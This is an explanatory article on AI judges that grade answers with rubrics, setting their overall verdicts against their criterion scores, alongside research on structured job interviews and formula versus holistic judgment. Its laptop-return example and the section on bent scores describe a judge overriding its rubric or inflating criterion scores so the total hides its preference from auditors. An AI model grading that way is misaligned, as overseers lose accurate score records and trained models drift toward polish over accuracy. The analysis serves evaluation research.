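# When AI judges override their own rubrics, and what research on hiring predicts

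## What is a rubric-guided AI judge, and what counts as overriding the rubric?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually from other language models. Research papers call it an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use AI judges for work that can't be checked with a test suite or an answer key, such as a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient. Human experts could grade this work, but that would be slow and expensive.

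A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading, often with weights and a description of each score level. The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the grader makes one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each of several dimensions. An atomic rubric is a list of small statements that are each either true of the answer or not.

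The wording of the rubric matters a good deal. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In one example, a shop takes back electronics within 30 days, but a chatbot's fluent answer gives a made-up 60-day window. A judge whose rubric only requires something "helpful, factual, and clear" may still score that answer high.

### Where the grades go

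Some benchmark results depend on rubric grades. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks modelled on their own work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion has a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, and negative weights are penalties. For example, one criterion deducts points if a response discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. An AI judge marks each criterion true or false. On 101 tasks, the researchers compared judges with experts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The best judge's agreement with experts was 0.605, and two experts' agreement with each other was 0.589.

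Public rankings of models also rely on such grades. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. AI judges apply rubrics in three of them, which together make up 35% of the index's weight.

Developers also use rubric grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that supplies these scores is called a reward model. The conventional type learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and returns only a number. A generative reward model writes reasons before its verdict. Developers can train one specifically to apply rubrics. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one that learned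 to match the median score of several stronger models on each criterion.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The model in training, the small Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers tried both a fixed formula and the judge's overall rating as the reward.

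A grading error that would misrank a model in a benchmark changes the model itself when it happens in training. For example, if the judge keeps rewarding polish over accuracy, the next version of the model will produce more polished answers.

### One grading, step by step

The judge receives a prompt, an answer to grade, the criteria and some instructions. For each criterion it returns a criterion score, which may be pass or fail or a level on a scale. In one of Artificial Analysis' evaluations, for instance, the judge sees the task, a single rubric item and the submitted files, and must return pass or fail with a short reason that cites evidence from the submission. The instructions forbid partial credit.

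Something then has to turn the criterion scores into an overall verdict, meaning a single score or preference for the whole answer. Under formula combination a program does this by a fixed rule, the same for every case. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a criterion score and each w its weight. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses a close variant, dividing the weight of the criteria that a report passes by the weight of all its criteria. Under holistic combination there is no fixed rule. The judge considers the evidence together and produces the overall verdict itself.

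A weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this is a problem in training, because a model can leave out something essential and earn the points back on easier criteria. Other fixed rules prevent this. One evaluation in the Artificial Analysis index gives credit only when an answer passes every criterion, and another gives a zero if a single blocking check fails.

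The judge can score the whole rubric in one call to the model (whole-rubric judging) or score each criterion in a separate call (per-criterion judging). *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses separate calls in its grading software to reduce halo, which occurs when one overall impression affects scores that should be independent.

Many judges compare two answers and pick the better one instead of scoring a single answer, and the two formats do not always agree. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges scored each answer twice on its own, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won when the judge compared the two directly. Mismatches were widespread, and even GPT-5-Chat, one of the more consistent models, did poorly on the harder questions. A judge that scores A above B in separate calls but picks B in a direct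 comparison may therefore be reacting to the change of format.

A case is easier to interpret when the judge gives its criterion scores and verdict in the same comparison. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), judges rated two answers against each other on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and then gave an overall verdict, all in a single pass.

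### Answers A and B

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether they can still return a laptop. Answer A is correct and nearly complete, but clumsy and a little curt. Answer B is warm and very well organised, but it gets the return deadline wrong. The rubric has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and it defines the overall score as a weighted sum of the four.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B, inflated scores |
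|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tone | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

A wins 4.1 to 3.6 on the judge's own scores, but the judge picks B as the better answer. This is an override, meaning an overall verdict that differs from the one the judge's own criterion scores imply under the stated rule.

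Without a stated rule there may be nothing to override. If the laptop rubric had no weights and all four criteria counted equally, B would win, 4.0 to 3.75. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) formalises this point. A rubric supports a winner only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. In the laptop case, A wins whenever twice the accuracy weight plus the completeness weight exceeds twice the combined weight of clarity and tone. A rubric that only lists the four criteria doesn't settle whether that condition holds, so a judge that picks a winner has added a value judgment of its own. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge does not declare the added premise, which is a fault but not a broken rule. With the trade-offs left unspecified, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol failed to declare it in 29.8% of 400 cases where the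 criteria verifiably favoured different answers.

Suppose the judge instead reaches the same preference by raising B's accuracy score to 5 and its completeness score to 4. B now totals 4.7, so the formula agrees with the verdict. An auditor who has only the score sheet finds no override, even though B still contains the wrong deadline. Raising each of the two original scores by just one point would have given B 4.3, which is also enough to beat A.

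### Overrides, bent scores and declared exceptions

An override is visible on the score sheet because the judge's overall verdict does not fit the scores it gave on individual criteria. If a program computes the total and nobody asks the judge for an overall verdict, the judge cannot override the rubric in this way.

Where the judge does give overall verdicts, Feuer and colleagues measure how closely those verdicts follow from the criterion scores, using a statistic they call schematic adherence. They fit two regressions that predict the verdicts from the scores, one with a plain weighted sum and one that adds squares and products of the scores. Schematic adherence is the share of variance in the verdicts that the better-fitting regression explains. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) notes that a low share means no weighting of the scores can account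 for the verdicts.

A judge can get a high share without following the rubric. The regression picks whatever weights fit best, so a judge that always weighted the four laptop criteria equally would get a share of 100% while ignoring the stated weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. So would a judge that inflated B's scores to match its preference.

That inflation is an example of bent scores, where the judge's overall impression of an answer affects the criterion scores and the total then seems to confirm the impression. Having a program add up the scores doesn't fix this, because the scores are already distorted. Scoring each criterion in a separate call should help, but probably not completely, because the judge still sees all of answer B, including its charm, when it scores accuracy.

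In a declared exception, the scores stay at 4.1 and 3.6, but someone with the authority to depart from them chooses B and records the reason. The reason might be that A tells the customer to post a damaged battery, a danger the rubric never mentions. A reviewer can see the original total, count how often exceptions occur and check later whether they were wise. With an ordinary override, the reviewer sees only that the scores and the choice don't match. Pan and colleagues propose something related for rubrics that leave the winner open: the evaluator states the extra trade-off, logs it and recomputes. Their procedure fills a gap in the rubric, whereas a declared exception goes against a result the rubric had settled.

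Misreading can look like any of these except the declared exception. If the judge misses the wrong deadline, it gives B a 5 for accuracy, the same score a flattering impression would produce. One way to tell the two apart is to put the same false deadline into dull prose. If the accuracy score drops, the polished writing had raised it. If it stays at 5, the judge missed the error.

Judges can also misread the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Researchers kept the conversation and the answer fixed and had another model rewrite the criterion to mean its opposite, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in 16.8% of the pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Low flip rates could come from a judge that relies on a general impression or from one that hardly reads the criterion, and the flip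 rate alone doesn't show which. Some of the rewritten criteria may also have been poor reversals.

Pan and colleagues more cleanly separated applying a rule from reading the answers. They gave six open-weight judges the results for each criterion, without the answer text, and told them to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The judges got every clear-cut case right, where one answer met that standard. But in 1,345 cases where each answer was better on at least one criterion, they named a winner anyway between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Since there was no text to misread, these errors were failures to apply the rule. When the researchers tested three models with reasoning switched on, violations fell to 2 in 9,720 judgments. Reading the answers introduced other errors. When given the actual answers, the original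 six judges got only 44.6% to 75.3% of the clear-cut cases right.

### The comparison with job interviews

In a structured interview, every candidate for a job gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a scale with described levels, often with a set way of adding up the scores. In an unstructured interview, the questions aren't fixed, and the interviewer forms an overall impression. Psychologists have studied for decades how much the structure helps. Like an AI judge with a rubric, an interviewer with a scoring sheet may face answers that are more fluent than correct, and can ignore the total or adjust the scores until the total matches their overall impression. But an AI judge can score accuracy in one call and tone in another with no memory of the first, while an interviewer can't forget one impression of a candidate while forming another.

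AI grading and hiring research use the word "criterion" differently. In AI grading, a criterion is an item on the rubric, such as accuracy or tone. In hiring research, it is the outcome that a score should predict, typically job performance, and "criterion validity" is how well the score predicts it. Hiring researchers would more likely call a rubric item a "rating dimension".

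## How much does structure improve a job interview?

Structured interviews usually predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) report that twelve meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) consistently favour structure. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on which studies researchers include and which statistical corrections they apply, and nobody has worked out which parts of the structure matter most.

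### The fifteen components

Researchers agreed that structure improved interviews long before they agreed on how to define it. Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) give the most detailed definition, listing 15 components. Seven concern content, meaning what the interviewer asks and hears, and eight concern evaluation, meaning what the interviewer does with the answers.

Levashina and colleagues asked 30 experts to rate how well each component fitted each group, and the ratings matched the original sorting for 14 of the 15. The exception was control of side information, which the experts leaned towards classing as evaluation. The reviewers then recorded the components used in each of 104 interviews from research published between 1997 and 2010.

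| Component | Group | Share of the 104 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Questions come from an analysis of the job | Content | 71% |
| Every applicant gets the same questions | Content | 74% |
| Limits on prompting and follow-up | Content | 27% |
| Better types of question, such as asking about past behaviour | Content | 78% |
| A longer interview or more questions | Content | 19% |
| Control of side information, such as test scores | Content | 17% |
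| No questions from the applicant until afterwards | Content | 6% |
| A rating for each answer, or several rating scales | Evaluation | 71% |
| Anchored scales, which describe what each score level means | Evaluation | 66% |
| Detailed notes | Evaluation | 19% |
| Several interviewers | Evaluation | 45% |
| The same interviewers for every applicant | Evaluation | 13% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | Evaluation | 4% |
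| Interviewer training | Evaluation | 52% |
| Statistical combination of the ratings | Evaluation | 11% |

Statistical combination is the hiring researchers' term for formula combination.

The average interview used 5.74 of the 15 components, split about evenly between the two groups. Two interviews can therefore both count as "structured" but share very few components.

### The validity estimates

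Validity here is the correlation between interview scores and a measure of job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) found a raw average validity of 0.24 across 106 correlations for structured interviews and 0.18 across 39 for unstructured ones.

Raw averages understate how well interviews predict job performance, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Even a perfect interview could not correlate perfectly with them. McDaniel and colleagues assumed that the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, meaning that two sets of ratings of the same employees would correlate at roughly 0.60. The standard correction divides the raw validity by the square root of that number, about 0.77, which raises the averages to 0.31 for structured interviews and 0.23 for unstructured ones. The other reason is range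 restriction, explained below. Correcting for that as well raises the averages to 0.44 and 0.33.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in a much-cited summary of hiring methods, gave higher figures of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. They used the same 1994 data but included only studies in which supervisors rated performance specially for the research, because they considered such ratings more accurate than routine appraisals. That left 36 correlations for structured interviews and only nine, from 531 people, for unstructured ones.

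### Range restriction

Suppose a firm interviews 100 people and hires the 50 with the highest scores. A researcher testing the interview can compare scores with job performance only for those 50. The low scorers are missing, including many who would have done the job badly, so the correlation looks weaker than it would have been across all 100.

The usual correction needs the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, in both groups. If r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the spread among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired, then

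corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Hiring the top half shrinks the spread to about 60% of what it was, so U is 1.67. A correlation of 0.30 among the people hired then corresponds to about 0.46 in the whole pool.

Now suppose the researcher tries the interview on the firm's current employees, who were hired by test score without this interview ever being used. Hiring the top test scorers narrows the spread of interview scores only to the extent that test and interview scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.50 and the firm hired the top 30%, the interview scores keep about 90% of their spread, and the correction raises 0.30 only to about 0.33.

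Researchers call a study of current staff "concurrent" and one that follows applicants "predictive". *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) centres on this distinction. Only predictive studies normally record the spread among applicants, so estimates of range restriction come from them. Meta-analysts had been applying the large corrections based on these estimates to every study, although most validation studies are concurrent. For the 1994 interview data, they used 14 estimates of restriction to correct the entire set.

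After Sackett and colleagues removed corrections they could not justify, the validity estimates for most of the highly ranked hiring methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20. Cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews fell less, to 0.42, and moved into first place. Unstructured interviews fell to 0.19.

| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 meta-analysis, raw averages | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
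| Same, corrected for unreliable performance ratings | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Same, also corrected for range restriction | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1998 summary, fully corrected | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 2022 re-estimate | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The wider gap in the last row comes from newer studies, not from fixing the corrections. The 2022 figures average two sets of data. In the older set, the basis for the 1998 summary, dropping the range restriction correction leaves 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones, a gap of only 0.10. The newer set is a meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues (2014), with re-estimated figures of 0.45 and 0.18. Its raw averages were already far apart, at 0.36 and 0.13.

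### The dispute over the corrections

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to what they see as a blanket rule against correcting concurrent studies. They argue that a missing estimate of restriction does not mean there was no restriction. They also point to older reviews in which concurrent and predictive studies produced similar raw validities, which would be surprising if restriction were severe in one design and trivial in the other. When a firm has no data on its own applicants, they would use the spread of scores in a national applicant pool, adjusted downwards. They cite Oh, Le and Roth (2023), *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, as evidence that scores can need a substantial correction even when they keep 90% of their spread.

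The published reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), accepts that some settings produce heavy restriction but argues that they are uncommon and do not account for most of the studies in these meta-analyses. If restriction is usually small, leaving it uncorrected makes the estimates only a little too low.

Other critics raise different objections. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower numbers but doubts that corrected validities should be used for selection at all. Kulikowski (2023) argues that the re-estimates involve too many subjective decisions.

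Much of this matters less than it seems to for whether structure helps, because a correction that treats both kinds of interview alike raises both figures by a similar proportion and leaves structured interviews ahead. A correction that treats them differently is a more serious challenge to that lead.

*Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed the 1994 data on the assumption that restriction was indirect, meaning that firms had selected people on something other than the interview score. It kept the original estimate that interview scores among the people studied had 68% of the spread among applicants, and used it for both kinds of interview.

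Indirect selection narrows the spread of the underlying quality that the interview measures, but leaves the random error in the scores as large as before. Unstructured interview scores contain more random error, so for them to have lost the same share of their spread, the underlying quality must have narrowed further, to 49% of its original spread compared with 60% for structured interviews. Unstructured interviews therefore get the larger correction, and both kinds end up at 0.56.

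Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. Their method looks for asymmetry in the published results and fills in the studies that seem to be missing. It added 19 studies to the 106 of structured interviews and none to the others, which left structured interviews at 0.45 and unstructured ones at 0.56. They present this adjustment as a sensitivity test, since nobody can check whether those 19 studies exist.

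The result is a useful warning, but it depends on that 68%. According to Sackett and colleagues, indirect selection can narrow scores by about that much only if the firm's earlier hiring method correlated at 0.80 or more with the method under study. That seems unlikely for most firms. Structured interviews were also ahead in the uncorrected averages of both data sets.

So structure probably does help in predicting job performance, though a gain as large as 0.23 depends heavily on one group of newer studies. The gain might be larger outside research, because casual interviews in ordinary firms probably do worse than the "unstructured" ones studied. McDaniel and colleagues make this point, noting that even their unstructured interviewers had to give a rating so that there was something to correlate. But the gain disappeared when the outcome was performance in training, where the corrected figures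 were 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones.

Results also vary widely around the averages. *Structured interviews* (Huffcutt and Murphy, 2023) gives the spread around the 2022 estimate as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24. At the low end of that range, a structured interview predicts about as well as the average unstructured one. Speaking ability is one of the causes Huffcutt and Murphy suspect. They imagine an excellent tax accountant who seems distant and loses to a livelier but less capable candidate, which could happen even with carefully written rating scales.

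### Which components produce the gain?

Huffcutt and Murphy say that validity varies partly with which components of structure an interview uses, and that this source of variation is largely unexplored. The components may also overlap. Chapman and Zweig (2005), in *Developing a Nomological Network for Interview Structure*, surveyed 592 interviewers and 812 interviewees and found that four elements described structure best: consistent questions, standardised evaluation, more sophisticated questions and rapport building.

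The limited evidence comes mostly from comparing studies that happened to use different methods. In the 1994 data, situational interviews, which asked what the applicant would do in a given situation, had a corrected validity of 0.50, against 0.39 for other job-related interviews and 0.29 for psychological ones. This suggests that the type of question matters, but all the situational interviews were also structured, and the data included only 16 correlations for them.

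Adding interviewers did not seem to help. Structured interviews had a validity of 0.46 with a single interviewer and 0.38 with a panel. Firms that use panels may differ from other firms in many ways, so this doesn't show that panels do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that every item on the list of 15 is an improvement.

Interviewers who could see applicants' cognitive test scores made worse predictions than interviewers who could not, with a validity of 0.26 against 0.45. McDaniel and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the scores are informative. The same pattern held within structured interviews (0.16 against 0.40) and within unstructured ones (0.34 against 0.57). The finding is tentative, because for more than half of the correlations nobody knew whether the interviewer had seen any scores. If it is right, giving a judge more relevant evidence can make the judge's predictions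 worse.

Structure more plausibly works by reducing noise. When several people rated the same interview, their ratings correlated at 0.84 on average if it was structured and 0.68 if it was not. A reanalysis by Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), described by Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, found that averaging three or four unstructured interviews gives about the same validity as one structured interview. On this account, much of the benefit of structure is consistency, which averaging several interviews can also provide.

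The gap between structured and unstructured interviews probably overstates what a rubric adds to an AI judge. Part of the consistency in a structured interview comes from the content components, above all from asking everyone the same questions. AI evaluations already have that, since every model on a benchmark answers the same prompts. A rubric adds only evaluation components, such as separate ratings and anchored scales.

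### The last step

In the 104 interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined, 71% had a rating for each answer or several rating scales, but only 11% used a formula to combine the ratings, so at least 60% had separate ratings and no reported formula. Of the 31 interviews for real hiring, 19% used a formula, compared with 3% of the 38 mock interviews set up for research.

Some of these interviews may have used a formula that the article did not mention. Reporting in this literature is patchy: one article claimed its interview had 11 of the 15 components but explicitly named only seven. But formulas should be most common in published research, because specialists design many of the interviews. McDaniel and colleagues observe that interviews in private firms typically have no scoring guide.

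So even an interview that researchers call structured usually leaves the last step, combining the ratings, to judgment. This is called holistic combination, and an AI judge does the same when it gives its own overall verdict.

However, the validity estimates don't measure that final judgment alone. Where a study reported results for each rating dimension, McDaniel and colleagues used the validity of a composite of the dimensions, while an earlier meta-analysis by Wiesner and Cronshaw (1988) used the interviewer's overall rating. Across 59 studies that both meta-analyses covered, the average validities were close, at 0.29 and 0.26, but the two teams' coding may also have differed in other ways. The well-known figure of 0.44 for structured interviews thus mixes interviewers' overall ratings with composites that researchers calculated afterwards, so we can't tell from it which predicts better.

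## Why do people combine scores worse than a fixed formula does?

People do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. They give the same kind of evidence more weight for one candidate than for the next, and any insight this adds is usually too small to make up for the error it adds. A formula applies the same weights every time, and even a formula with rough weights often predicts better than an expert with the same evidence.

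A proper test of whether people combine scores worse than a formula gives both the same evidence and compares their predictions with the same outcome. The usual interview validities can't show the difference directly.

### People against formulas

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviews 17 studies that ran this test, with 25 separate samples of workers or students. The evidence included ability tests, interviews, school records and assessment centre exercises (simulated job tasks). The people combining it were mostly assessors, counsellors and admissions staff. They often had more evidence than the formula used, and the reviewers avoided comparisons in which the formula had more evidence than the people.

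Many of the formulas were regressions, which choose the weights that best fit one sample. Testing a regression on that same sample overstates how well it predicts, so Kuncel and colleagues scaled the results down in two ways. Their main estimate assumes that an organisation keeps refining its weights as data come in. The stricter estimate assumes that the organisation fits the weights once and then uses them on new applicants.

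| Outcome | Samples | Formula, main estimate | Formula, stricter estimate | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula predicts job performance and grades clearly better than people do on either estimate. Its advantage in predicting advancement disappears on the stricter estimate. The training result looks large, but it is based on only 188 people.

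In five of the nine job performance samples, the formula was an equally weighted sum or average, so there were no weights to overfit. It beat the people in all five, by 0.07 to 0.12. That range is probably a more cautious estimate of the formula's advantage than the headline gap of 0.16.

Even the smaller gap could matter to an employer. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm that hires 30% of its applicants can lose about a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its selection methods would otherwise bring if it combines the scores holistically.

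The studies did not report enough detail to correct for range restriction or for unreliable measures of performance. Kuncel and colleagues expect these corrections would widen the gap. In one awkward case, they also had to compare a formula result from one meta-analysis with overall ratings from another.

People did better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, Robertson and Hall's 1964 study of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings correlated with later academic achievement at 0.74, while the formula's predictions correlated at 0.54. The faculty also had one kind of academic record that the formula left out. With so few students, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.86, so the faculty's advantage may be luck, or they may have known something useful that was not in the formula.

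The pattern extends beyond hiring and admissions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. Formulas were substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as viewing an outcome through a lens made of cues, which are pieces of evidence such as a test score or a rating of one interview answer. Each cue has some real relationship with the outcome, and the judge gives it a weight that may not match that relationship.

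To apply the idea, researchers fit two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judge's own predictions. Five quantities follow:

- Achievement is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome. Hiring researchers would call it the judge's validity.
- Environmental predictability, Re, is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
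- Consistency, Rs, is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is 1 for a judge who applies the same weights to everyone.
- The match of weights, G, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's usual weights rank people much as the best weights would.
- Extra insight, C, is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge's departures from the usual weights tend to be in the right direction.

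The lens model equation connects them:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first part is what the judge gains from weighing the cues, and the second is what the judge gains from everything else.

Suppose the best formula has a validity of 0.50 (Re = 0.50). An experienced interviewer uses nearly the right weights (G = 0.90) but applies them unevenly (Rs = 0.70). With no extra insight, the interviewer's achievement is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 0.32. With a little extra insight (C = 0.10), the second part adds 0.10 × 0.87 × 0.71, or about 0.06, and achievement rises to about 0.38.

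That is still well below 0.50, and most of the loss comes from inconsistency. If the interviewer kept the same imperfect weights but applied them identically to everyone, achievement would be 0.45. To match the best formula without becoming more consistent, the interviewer would need a C of about 0.30.

Inconsistency is sometimes justified. An interviewer might notice that an applicant's glowing references all come from relatives, and rightly ignore them. This lowers Rs but should raise C. Departures from the usual weights reduce the first part of the equation even when they are wise, and add to the second part only if they track the outcome. Managers who overrule test scores therefore make better predictions only if their C is large enough to offset the loss.

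The equation is also useful for diagnosing judges. Squaring Rs gives the share of variance in a judge's predictions that a weighted sum of the cues explains, which is only 49% in the example. Schematic adherence measures something close to this in an AI judge.

### How much insight do judges add?

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected lens model statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The tasks ranged from made-up laboratory exercises to real forecasts by experts. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.

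Judges were reasonably good overall, with an average achievement of 0.55. Their consistency averaged 0.80 and their match of weights averaged 0.81, but C averaged only 0.05, with a median of 0. Applying each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have raised average achievement to an estimated 0.64.

The figure for C is probably a little low, because many papers did not report it and Karelaia and Hogarth entered 0 for those. This was a sensible assumption for laboratory tasks, which make up most of the data, because experimenters often generate the outcome from the cues and leave nothing else to notice. In the 48 field studies, the average C was 0.09.

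The results for experts are the best evidence that formulas don't always beat human judgment. Across 27 tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, and applying the experts' own weights consistently would have improved accuracy by only about 0.01, because their insight roughly offset the accuracy they lost through inconsistency.

Some of that insight may have been ordinary evidence that the researchers did not record. C was 0.13 when judges had to find or work out the cues themselves and 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. A formula might have used the extra evidence too if someone had written it down. The experts' weights were also not especially good, with an average G of 0.68, so a formula with better weights could still have beaten them. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* cautions that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement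 error and similar problems, which could distort comparisons between groups such as experts and novices.

Judges also found it harder to use the right weights as the number of cues grew. G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. A person would therefore find it difficult to combine the scores from a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria mentally.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that practice improved people's judgments, as did information about how the cues related to the outcome. They found no evidence that judgments improved when people learned the outcomes or saw the weights they had been using. This may partly explain why years of interviewing don't teach people to combine scores as well as a formula does. An employer eventually sees how a recruit performs, but nobody explains which parts of the interview predicted that performance.

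### Replacing judges with models of themselves

If inconsistency is the main problem, a formula that copies the judge should outperform the judge. Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) with 29 clinical psychologists. Each looked at the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, so the weights described how that psychologist weighted the scores and used no information about the true diagnoses.

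Eighty-six percent of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were copied from. The improvement was small, with average validity rising from 0.28 to 0.31, but it held up on new patients. When Goldberg built the models from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% still did better than their psychologist.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a validity of 0.35. A model of that average did no better, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

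Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, shows that treating the models as distillations of each judge's expertise gives the judges' weights too much credit. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, compared the models with formulas that put the cues on a common scale and counted each in the right direction, but set the size of the weights at random.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
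|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights roughly matched or beat the judges' own weights in every task except the one with ellipses. Equal weights beat both in every task, and they also beat fitted weights in three of the four tasks that had a figure for them. Fitted weights were clearly better only for the psychiatric patients, where they could be fitted to 861 cases.

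Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be highly correlated. If two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated, a formula that counts X double and one that counts Y double produce totals that correlate at 0.80. If the cues are positively correlated, as test scores usually are, the correlation between the totals is even higher.

This is encouraging for rubrics, whose weights usually come from opinion rather than data on outcomes. But it applies to rankings of many cases, and close individual decisions can still depend on the weights. In the laptop example, switching from the stated weights to equal ones changed the winner. The argument also assumes that more of each cue is better, regardless of the other cues.

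Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and scoring evidence and bad at combining it. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors scored specific features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. A regression on the feature scores predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival.

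Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and statistical models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting for some very skewed ratios, and found that 72% of the models beat the officer they were based on. The result changed with a technical adjustment, which suggests that the officers and models were close on this task. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was enough to classify 80% of the firms correctly.

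### Interviews with random answers

Inconsistency explains why a person does worse than a formula with the same evidence, but not why extra evidence could make the person's predictions worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested whether an interview can make predictions worse, and used a strange kind of interview to find out why.

In the first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a particular semester. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject, year and courses. Before predicting, they also learned the student's previous grade average, and the experimenters told them it was the best single predictor.

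Dana and colleagues assigned the interviewers to one of three groups. The first could ask anything. The second could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and got truthful replies. The third had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the student secretly began answering by a rule unrelated to the truth. The student said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

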